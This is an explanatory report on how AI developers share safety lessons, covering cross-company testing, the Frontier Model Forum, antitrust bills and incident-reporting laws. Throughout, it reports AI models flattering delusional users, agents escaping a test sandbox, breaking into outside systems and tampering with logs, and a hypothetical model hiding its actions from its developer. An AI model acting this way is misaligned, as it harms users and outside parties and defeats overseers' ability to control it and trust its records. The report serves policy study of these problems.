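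| What the test measured | Tester | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattery | Anthropic | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Obeying the developer's instructions over the user's | OpenAI | Claude was slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest |
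| Resisting attempts to break its safeguards | OpenAI | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70% of them; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

The results on flattery are the most relevant to GPT-4o. Some models went beyond praise and supported simulated users who seemed delusional. Anthropic saw this most often in its own Claude Opus 4 and in GPT-4.1, rather than in GPT-4o. The model usually questioned the belief and suggested getting help at first, then became encouraging a few turns after the user ignored the advice. A developer that read OpenAI's post-mortem as an account of one bad update to one model would not have expected to find this behavior in a competitor's products.

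The companies learned more about problems in each other's models than about the causes, because neither could examine how the other had trained its models. Each company's tests also suited its own models best. OpenAI had developed some of its prompts by attacking its own models and then reused them on Claude, so they may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses. Anthropic tested GPT-4o without ChatGPT's extra instructions and filters, so its findings may not apply to the product most people use.

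It is less clear that either company changed anything as a result. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results had taught them about limitations of Anthropic's models, but didn't name any resulting change. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities. It pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, but credited its own methods for them. The exchange is good evidence that the companies disclosed their findings and noticed each other's, and both may well have gone further in private.

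### The agreement that may have lapsed

The companies later worked on a binding version. On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they and their lawyers had discussed a contract earlier in the year. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would keep none of the other's data.

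Press accounts disagree about what happened next. Mint wrote that the companies were still negotiating, and *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) added that the details might change. The Information's headline describes the near-deal as past. A Korean report from SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, cites a person who did not know whether the companies had finalised the agreement before the Hugging Face breach in July. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeats, third-hand, a podcast's claim that they had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Both companies declined to comment, and neither appears to have announced a signed agreement by early December, so the deal has most likely stalled.

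Even a signed agreement would not have caught that summer's failures. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, and the draft excluded unreleased models. The problem also arose in OpenAI's own test environment, which Anthropic would never have seen. The agreement would have worked better for problems like flattery, which show up in ordinary conversation with a released model.

Musk has proposed going further, with rivals reviewing each other's models before release and leading companies holding a call every few weeks about safety and security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, July 2026). A review before release could stop a failure before it reached anyone, but it would also show a competitor an unfinished product.

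### Can the failure itself spread?

Developers train their models on web text, which now includes many of Sydney's replies, Grok's posts, and articles about both. A model trained on this text may learn to imitate a hostile chatbot, just as it learns to imitate a ghost or a bard. When a conversation starts to resemble the old transcripts, the model might continue in that voice. A failure at one company would then raise the risk of a similar failure at another, without anyone at either company deciding that it should.

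The best-documented case of a model reproducing recorded misbehaviour is Grok 4 giving its surname as "MechaHitler", but the name came from a web search, so the case doesn't show that training on such stories has the same effect. The story was also about Grok itself, not another company's chatbot.

Some indirect evidence supports an effect of training. Lu and colleagues found a similar range of personas in three companies' models, which probably comes from the training text, though this is only weak evidence about Sydney in particular. Bowman and colleagues saw models from both companies drift into effusive gratitude and spiritual talk in very long conversations, though OpenAI's did so less often. Shared web text could explain the resemblance, but so could similar post-training methods.

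Sydney's history shows that a model's persona can fail without an earlier example to copy. OpenAI had given Microsoft the model by the summer of 2022, months before the transcripts that made Sydney famous existed. Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have not publicly blamed any persona failure on another chatbot's transcripts. Musk came closest when he complained about "garbage" in Grok's foundation model, but he seems to have meant web text in general.

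The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A researcher could test it by training two copies of a small model on the same text, with everything about Sydney removed for one of them, and putting both through long, hostile conversations. The worrying result would be if the copy trained on the Sydney material turned hostile more often without being asked to. Imitating Sydney on request would only show that it had learned the story.

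A more direct route is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The cheaper model could pick up the stronger model's flaws as well as its skills. If a company had distilled the April version of GPT-4o, it might have copied that model's flattery and had to fix it without knowing how OpenAI's training had produced it.

### Are safety findings too valuable to share?

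Bowman and colleagues wrote that companies publish a significant share of their work on alignment testing late or not at all, and that this limits what developers can learn from each other. Ehsan argues that companies have a commercial reason to hold back, since revealing where a model breaks hurts the company immediately while everyone shares the safety benefit. A rival with access to the model could also collect its outputs for distillation.

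The delays may have causes other than commercial interest. A finding may be unfinished, publishing takes time that researchers could spend on the next model, and a description of a working attack can help attackers.

OpenAI's May account is a good answer to the commercial argument, because it contained a useful lesson without revealing what a competitor would presumably most like to have. It described which kinds of signal OpenAI combined and how its launch decision went wrong, but left out the signals' weights. The distillation worry also seems overstated for cross-tests of public models, since any paying customer can already collect their outputs. Ehsan himself expects banks, hospitals and governments to pay for models that outsiders have checked, once regulators require such checks, which would give companies a commercial reason to be more open.

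That incentive mostly rewards good results, though. A company can sell a certificate, but customers seem unlikely to pay extra to read about a failure. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason for secrecy when explaining a failure would reveal their training methods. If Gwern was right that hurried post-training caused Sydney's behaviour, Microsoft and OpenAI could not have explained the failure properly without describing how they trained the model.

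Liability may be the harder obstacle, because it gives companies a reason to avoid warnings from rivals. Musk said that a company's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A cross-test gives a company that kind of warning in writing, about its own model, so a cautious lawyer might prefer never to receive one. A public post-mortem is safer to read because it doesn't warn any particular company.

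## Private sharing through the industry's own bodies

Companies that are nervous about receiving written warnings from rivals can agree beforehand on what they will tell each other and how they may use it. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out such terms with experts and lawyers from its member companies, and in March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The forum had been responsible for this sharing since its launch in July 2023, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

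### What the members may share

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. Anything they share has to fall into one of three categories.

| Category | Meaning | The forum's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
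| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical or biological weapons, hacking, acting autonomously |

A company that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards, fixing weaknesses in the company's own systems, preparing for incidents, and generating artificial training examples to close a known safety gap.

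Suppose Alder and Birch, the invented companies from earlier, both belong to the forum, and Alder sends Birch 500 jailbreaks that worked on Alder's chatbot. The terms allow Birch to try them on its own chatbot and train it to refuse them. Birch would break the terms if its sales team used the list to tell customers that Alder's product was unsafe.

Safety lessons are harder to separate from commercial ones when they concern a chatbot's character. If Alder explained how it had stopped its chatbot from flattering users, Birch could use the same method to make its own chatbot safer, and some customers would probably prefer the result. Birch would then have gained a commercial advantage from a safety lesson without doing anything improper.

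The forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It describes these arrangements only in general terms. Since the agreement is voluntary, a member can presumably decline to share a failure.

Before the formal exchange began, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the forum made sure that the right researchers at the other companies heard about them. This may be one of its more useful services, because companies can't learn from a rival's public post if the people who could act on it never read it.

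### The claimed results

About a year after the signing, the forum reported in a progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said this had supported the companies' efforts to make their models safer. The forum had also used the agreement to write guidance on handling "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity, meaning questions that a student and an attacker might both ask, and to compile datasets for testing models on such prompts. It planned to say more about this work later in 2026.

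The guidance and datasets are the most specific results the forum has described. It has not said how many items members exchanged, which companies contributed, or how many items led to a change, so one company might have supplied most of the material. If the forum is right, the update shows that members shared information, and the forum's claim in May of "concrete" improvements would show that they acted on it. Neither account includes evidence that any member avoided a failure that another had already experienced.

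Some secrecy is reasonable, but the forum could publish totals without describing any attack. To use invented numbers, it could report that members had shared 40 vulnerabilities, that five of the six companies had tested their models for all of them, that 22 tests had found the same flaw in a second company's model, and that companies had fixed 19 of these. Outsiders would then know what the forum was claiming, though they would still have to trust its counts.

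The forum said in its update that it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models, and it repeated this aim in May 2026. It is unclear whether xAI or anyone else has joined since then. xAI's December 2025 framework refers to the forum's published testing practices, so xAI reads at least some of what the forum publishes.

### Four failures put to the test

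The agreement covers flaws that compromise a model's "intended functionality," which could mean almost anything, including a chatbot that becomes rude. But the forum also describes the exchange as narrowly scoped and meant for risks to national security and public safety. Whether a persona failure qualifies depends on which description a company applies.

The table applies the pilot's terms to the main failures in this history. Microsoft's trouble with Sydney came two years before the agreement, so that row is hypothetical.

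| Failure | Closest category | Does it fit? | Who would have missed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney, 2023 | Vulnerabilities | Arguably | Every developer outside the six |
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Vulnerabilities | Doubtful | Every developer outside the six, including xAI |
| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | Vulnerabilities | Arguably | All six members, because xAI was outside |
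| Break-ins during hacking tests, 2026 | Capabilities of concern | Clearly | Developers outside the six, and the testing firm Irregular |

Sydney fits the broad phrase, since Microsoft did not intend its chatbot to threaten people, but it fits the narrow purpose badly. The forum says that a narrow scope lets it bring together the teams that work directly on the risks in question, which are mostly weapons and hacking. The engineers who shape a chatbot's personality probably work elsewhere in the company, so the lesson might not have reached them even if Microsoft had shared it.

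OpenAI's problem with flattery is a poorer fit, because the company's own training of GPT-4o caused it and no attacker was involved. A chatbot that endorses impulsive plans can endanger its users, though "public safety" suggests harm on a larger scale. OpenAI could in principle have privately shared what it left out of its public account, such as the weights of its reward signals, but the forum's arrangements protect that kind of intellectual property. xAI, the developer known to have taken note of the episode, would have received nothing through this channel.

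Grok's outburst happened because an update revived discarded instructions. Leftover code can cause problems at any software company, so this failure may fall outside the agreement the forum announced, which covers vulnerabilities "unique to frontier AI". The stronger case for including the incident is that users baited Grok with what the forum calls adversarial inputs. Either way, xAI could not send or receive information under the agreement, so the six members had to learn about the incident from xAI's public statement, which was unusually detailed.

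The 2026 break-ins are a good test of the forum, because its own examples include both hacking and autonomy and all four developers belonged to the pilot. Yet Anthropic said OpenAI's public announcement prompted its search, and OpenAI and Google heard about the faulty tests from Irregular. Outsiders cannot tell whether the members also used the forum. Google, for example, might have sent the others its transcripts of Gemini stopping partway through an attack, even though it told the public nothing until September.

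OpenAI's own teams failed to pass early warnings to each other before the Hugging Face breach. This suggests another limit of the forum, since a company's representative there can't pass on a warning that hasn't reached them.

Leaks of private data through images and links fit the agreement better than any persona failure, because they start with the kind of hostile input that the forum gives as an example. New cases still appeared at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic after all three had signed. This is weak evidence against the forum, because all three already knew about the flaw, and more sharing between companies would have done little to stop their own product teams from repeating it.

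### Why antitrust law worries competitors

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. Regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange sensitive information because it can make such agreements easier to reach. If the developer Alder tells its rival Birch how an attacker got around its safeguards, that doesn't harm customers. But if Alder adds that it will hold back its next model until it has a fix, and Birch promises to do the same, they have agreed to delay products that customers want. A customer or competitor could sue even if they had an excellent reason for the delay.

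According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies and government agencies share information about hacking threats without liability or antitrust concerns, though in February 2026 Congress renewed it only until the end of September. Supporters of a similar law for AI argue that companies have no equivalent protection when they warn each other about threats to their models.

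The developers disagree about how much they need an antitrust waiver. In mid-September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think a waiver was necessary, Asianet Newsable reported, citing Bloomberg. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

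Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they seem to have meant different things. Lehane was talking about cooperation on safety, which Bloomberg distinguished from a wider agreement to slow or halt development. Amodei had just urged the industry to "pace the frontier", which would involve competitors limiting what they build.

The forum's experience supports Lehane on information sharing. Its members had exchanged jailbreaks and vulnerabilities for a year under rules that their lawyers accepted. Antitrust law also does not seem to explain why companies stayed silent in the cases described earlier. Google kept Gemini's break-ins quiet because it did not think it had to announce them. A company can also publish a lesson, as OpenAI did with flattery, and a public post is hard to mistake for a secret deal.

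### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), with a companion bill in the House. Their main concern was distillation by foreign developers. A one-page summary of the bill from Schiff's office gives the example of Chinese companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. A developer that catches such an operation could warn its rivals to look for the same pattern of accounts.

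The bill goes well beyond distillation. It lists six risks: foreign theft or misuse of a model, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, AI that improves itself dangerously, and weak protection against unauthorised access. For these risks it would exempt two activities from antitrust law:

1. Companies could exchange information or assistance in good faith.
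2. Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI, if they first sent written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) names the Frontier Model Forum as one of the channels the bill would protect. Google is the only one of the six pilot members on the sponsors' list of supporters.

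The protection is limited because it is an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would then have to prove that it probably qualified. It would have to show that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what it did served another purpose. The second point could be hard to show for distillation, since a company that stops rivals from copying its model is also protecting its sales.

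A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop a joint action that seemed likely to increase AI risks overall. Presumably, a joint pause by several careful developers might increase those risks if a careless developer overtook them.

The clause that rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets applies only to exchanges of information. Joint delays would have to meet the purpose test and be reported to the Justice Department, which would have to keep the notice from the public. Outsiders might therefore never learn that several companies had agreed to postpone their models at the same time, or why.

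Of the failures in the table, the Hugging Face breach best fits the six risks, because OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox meant to contain them and some tried to tamper with logs. Claude's break-ins fit less clearly. Claude mostly believed it was taking part in an exercise, so it is debatable whether it reduced anyone's ability to control it. The Sydney, Grok and GPT-4o failures fit none of the six. Companies could go on sharing lessons from those three as they do now, but a lawyer with a list of protected subjects might become warier of sharing anything that is not on it.

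Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a campaign group that supports the bill, argued that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a sensible argument for passing the bill, but it also implies that companies stay silent partly for other reasons. The bill would permit sharing but not require it.

### Opposition, and the defence bill

Most of the criticism concerns joint limits on development. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the Trump administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", or building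 barriers against competitors (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The suspicion is reasonable, because a joint pause would do less harm to the companies already in front, and they would help decide when it ended. That suspicion is a much weaker objection to exchanging jailbreaks or accounts of a failed test. The sponsors put both activities in one bill, which may have made the less controversial one harder to pass.

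The Banks–Schiff proposal's best chance was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In the House, Bob Latta, a Republican, had offered a parallel amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). By mid-September, according to Bloomberg's unnamed source, the proposal was part of the defence package. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year, which leaves open whether it was still in the bill by mid-September.

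On 4 December, negotiators from the two chambers expected to release the final bill within days, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The text was not yet public, so outsiders could not tell whether the exemption had survived. If it hasn't, the separate bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, and its sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, according to the election results in Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

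### A self-regulator for advanced AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body that would set rules for developers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

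Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, but nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to belong, FINRA can fine or expel its members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too. They lost it when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, an article in The Information based on unnamed sources, reports that they then decided to go ahead without the government. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting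 safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

Unlike the forum's exchange, common standards could require companies to act on a lesson. If one company's failure led the authority to add a test, every member would have to run it, even if its staff had never read the post-mortem. One example would have been a required test for flattery after April 2025. A certification scheme for testing firms might have required Irregular to prove that its environments were closed, or at least to record what its customers had agreed to.

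Tests before release would not have prevented xAI's July failure, which came from a code change to a model already in use, or the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing. The rules on reporting incidents would matter more in those cases. A strict rule might have required Google to report Gemini's break-ins in July or August, when it was able to say nothing. But other developers would learn little from a report that the authority only files, and the reported plans do not explain who would see the reports or whether they would have to include a cause.

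Membership may matter as much as the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already exchange information through the forum, so a new body would add least for them. It would add more by bringing in xAI, Mistral and other developers outside the pilot, though some may not want to follow standards written by their largest competitors. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.

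Other critics doubt that the industry can police itself at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, Stan reports, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also sceptical. The FINRA model is a poor answer to these critics as long as the AI version lacks the compulsory membership, penalties and government supervisor that give FINRA its force. Without compulsory membership, a company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave.

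The founders hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and their working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive. As of early December, they do not appear to have announced a launch.

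## Whether mandatory incident reports reach other developers

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can choose to share nothing, because its agreement is voluntary. By contrast, California, New York and the European Union require developers to report the most serious failures. Those reports go to officials, though, so other developers learn from them only if someone passes the lessons on.

### What developers have to report

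California's law, SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The developer must report a "critical safety incident". According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

1. Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or injury.
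2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

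New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. An encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, lists the same four kinds of incident.

| Rules | Developers report to | The Hugging Face breach | What other developers can learn |
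| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Below the threshold, officials said | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Law not yet in force | Yearly reports on AI safety, from 2028 |
| European Union | EU authorities | OpenAI notified them | Developers have no duty to share lessons routinely |

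Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that finds an old failure in its records still has to report it.

In both states, a report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers don't have to give a cause or a remedy, which a competitor would need most.

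California also keeps the reports confidential. Its public records law does not apply to them, and officials may share them only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The yearly summary for the legislature and the governor must combine and anonymise the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Suppose a model at Alder, the invented developer from earlier, edits its activity logs to hide what it did, and Alder reports this to California. The following January, the state might announce that it had reviewed one incident of deception. Birch would learn that a model somewhere had deceived its developer, but not how the model did it or which of Birch's own logs to check.

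Either state may also let developers follow a federal rule instead. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that New York's new oversight office can approve federal standards for this purpose. In California the federal rule must be at least as strict, but it need not require any report to the state, so California could have nothing to summarise.

### The gap around the Hugging Face breach

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California officials said the July breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The breach apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so under the law only deception could have made it reportable. Some of the agents tried to tamper with logs, and the law's exception for tests of deception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. Officials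 presumably decided that the tampering did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Claude's and Gemini's break-ins would not have counted as incidents under the law either, nor would the failures of Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok. The law's yearly review will not change this, because it covers which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident.

Even if the breach had qualified, the report would have done little for other developers. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach at Hugging Face on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to tell California. By then OpenAI's public announcement was two weeks old, and Anthropic had already searched its own records and published what it found. New York's 72-hour deadline would have run out on 23 July, the day Anthropic started searching, but reports to both states are confidential, so Anthropic would not have seen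 one.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. But the EU does not require an independent investigation, and developers do not have to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Nothing public suggests that the notification led any other developer to check its systems.

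The EU's code of practice asks developers to monitor incident databases, but these would not include a failure that a company reported only to officials, because it would not make the news.

### What GovAI proposes

In the GovAI brief published on 18 September 2026, Zaheed Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies they had breached and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reports. The table pairs each of Kara's seven recommendations with a 2026 case it might have affected.

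| Recommendation | Case it might have affected |
| --- | --- |
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI's agents first got unintended internet access about six weeks before the breach |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The models broke into outside systems during tests |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR and Redwood Research could examine only one week of events |
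| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | OpenAI linked the breach to its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed it |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Anthropic could search 141,006 test runs because it had kept the records |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them, and share the lessons | Outsiders could not verify the fixes that Irregular promised |

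*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on reporting in nine safety-critical industries, defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. In California, the recommendation to report near misses would matter more than the one about tests, because SB 53 has no general exemption for failures inside a company, and its reporting form includes a question about internal use. The law's main gap is that its threshold of harm is too high.

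A near-miss rule might have helped OpenAI itself, where the warning signs from late May never reached the managers who needed them. Under such a rule, someone would have had to write down what the agents had done and decide who else should know. But the team might have thought the behaviour too minor to report, and a team that doesn't warn its own colleagues may not report to the state either.

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly. This would reduce companies' fear that a report will become evidence against them, which is one reason they stay silent. It would not address Musk's worry about warnings from rivals. If Alder's report reached Birch, and Birch released a model with the same fault, the safe harbour would protect Alder but not Birch, which would have ignored a written warning. A law meant to spread lessons may therefore also need to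 protect the companies that receive them.

Most of Kara's recommendations would give officials more and better information, but only the last would clearly pass it on to other developers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) had already proposed sharing information about risks and safety measures with other developers as well as governments, so that they could update their safety policies.

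Officials who shared lessons from incident reports would have to choose between protecting the company and giving useful detail, because the details that would help rivals most would also identify it. California removes names and combines cases, but so few companies train the largest models that rivals could often still guess who had failed. Naming the company may be simpler. Anthropic and OpenAI both named themselves last summer, and Anthropic would have learned less from an anonymous notice that some developer's model had got online.

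### Would broader laws discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum made the main argument against a broad mandate in its May 2026 brief, four months before GovAI's. It thinks near misses and other early signs usually belong in voluntary channels, and that companies might share fewer of them if laws required too many reports. Broad definitions could also give officials so many reports that they miss the serious ones. Short deadlines could force companies to report before they understand the cause.

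The forum's most convincing example shows how a reporting law could delay sharing between developers. Suppose Alder and Birch are two developers, and Alder's agent finds an open route to the internet during a test but does not use it. Alder can now tell Birch within days. If the law required developers to report such events, Alder's message to Birch would prove that Alder had known about this one. Alder's lawyers would want to decide whether the event had to be reported before the message was sent, and Birch might hear weeks later or never.

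This is a real risk, but the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and its brief gives no example of an AI company that held back a warning because of a reporting law. Voluntary disclosure also had limits in the summer of 2026. Even if Google told the forum's other members about Gemini's break-ins, developers outside the forum, such as xAI and Mistral, would have learned nothing until the press found out.

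Whether mandatory reporting would produce too many reports to read depends on which incidents lawmakers require developers to report. If the rule covered only cases where a model got into someone else's systems without permission, the cases that became public in 2026 would have produced about a dozen reports by a rough count, few enough for any agency to read. Requiring a report for every blocked escape attempt could produce thousands.

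OpenAI has suggested something close to that narrow rule. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked the state to make developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. That would cover the events that California's law missed in July, but the proposed duty is to monitor, and the passage Engadget quotes does not mention telling other developers.

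The two sides disagree less than it seems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports for a defined set of incidents, voluntary reports for everything else, and an independent agency to investigate significant cases. The forum also wants separate channels for serious and minor events. They could disagree about whether reporting should be mandatory when a model breaks into a stranger's database and does no lasting damage, but voluntary reporting seems hard to justify there because the database's owner never agreed to take the risk. Lawmakers could leave lesser events to the forum and specify that a message to another developer does not by itself trigger a mandatory report.

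The forum also describes incident reporting as a tool for oversight that typically runs one way, from companies to the authorities. It leaves learning to voluntary exchange. That fairly describes California's law, but it isn't a reason to keep the law that way. An agency that already holds an account of a failure could, at little cost, send the failure's cause and remedy to every developer, including those the forum has not admitted.

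### Australia's review and proposed law

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for a law on the most advanced models, a new regulator to enforce it and "significant penalties" for companies that break it. The same day it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into a government health website. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman.

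The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations. They include considering mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents. Such a requirement would cover much of what California's law leaves out. The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

The government's announcement did not mention such protections, although a parliamentary committee had recommended them in October. The committee wanted to extend Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use voluntarily disclosed information against the company that supplied it. Without similar rules, Australia could have the broad duty that GovAI wants but not the safe harbour meant to encourage candour.

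The proposed law would not send lessons directly to other developers. Companies would have to notify the government rapidly, secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. The regulator could pass on lessons indirectly by learning from one company's report and then requiring a precaution of everyone. Other developers would then learn the remedy but perhaps not the cause of the failure, and Birch's trouble with Alder's ten-exchange limit shows how that can go wrong. The government has not published a draft of the law or settled what counts as an incident.

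### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, the day before Australia's announcement, governments and AI companies signed a declaration at a Paris meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Macron said everyone had committed to better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories in general terms to information sharing and early warning systems. On serious incidents, though, they only "recognize the value" of aligning their definitions and sharing timely information, including between AI companies. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The declaration is one of the few government-backed texts to mention companies warning each other, but it doesn't require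 any signatory to do so.

The signatories made a firmer promise about tests, agreeing to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and protocols. Another developer could run such a test on its own model without knowing how the model that failed it was trained. But test results don't describe what went wrong in use, and the repository could grow without including any post-mortems.

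OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google and Meta did not, so the signatories exclude two of the four developers whose models broke into outside systems. The United States and China did not sign either. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak, and Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties.

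### The White House accord

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed the Trump administration's AI accord. CNA (2026) reported that officials met the six companies on 3 December and set dates for putting it into practice.

- By 31 December, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It should also have announced how it will introduce controls to stop models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
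- By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for these controls. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance.

The access controls are a response to the kind of failure that became public in July. If the companies keep to the dates, all six will have adopted a precaution against it, including xAI, whose models were not involved in the summer's known break-ins. The lesson would spread much as it would under a new Australian standard, because a government asks everyone for the same safeguard.

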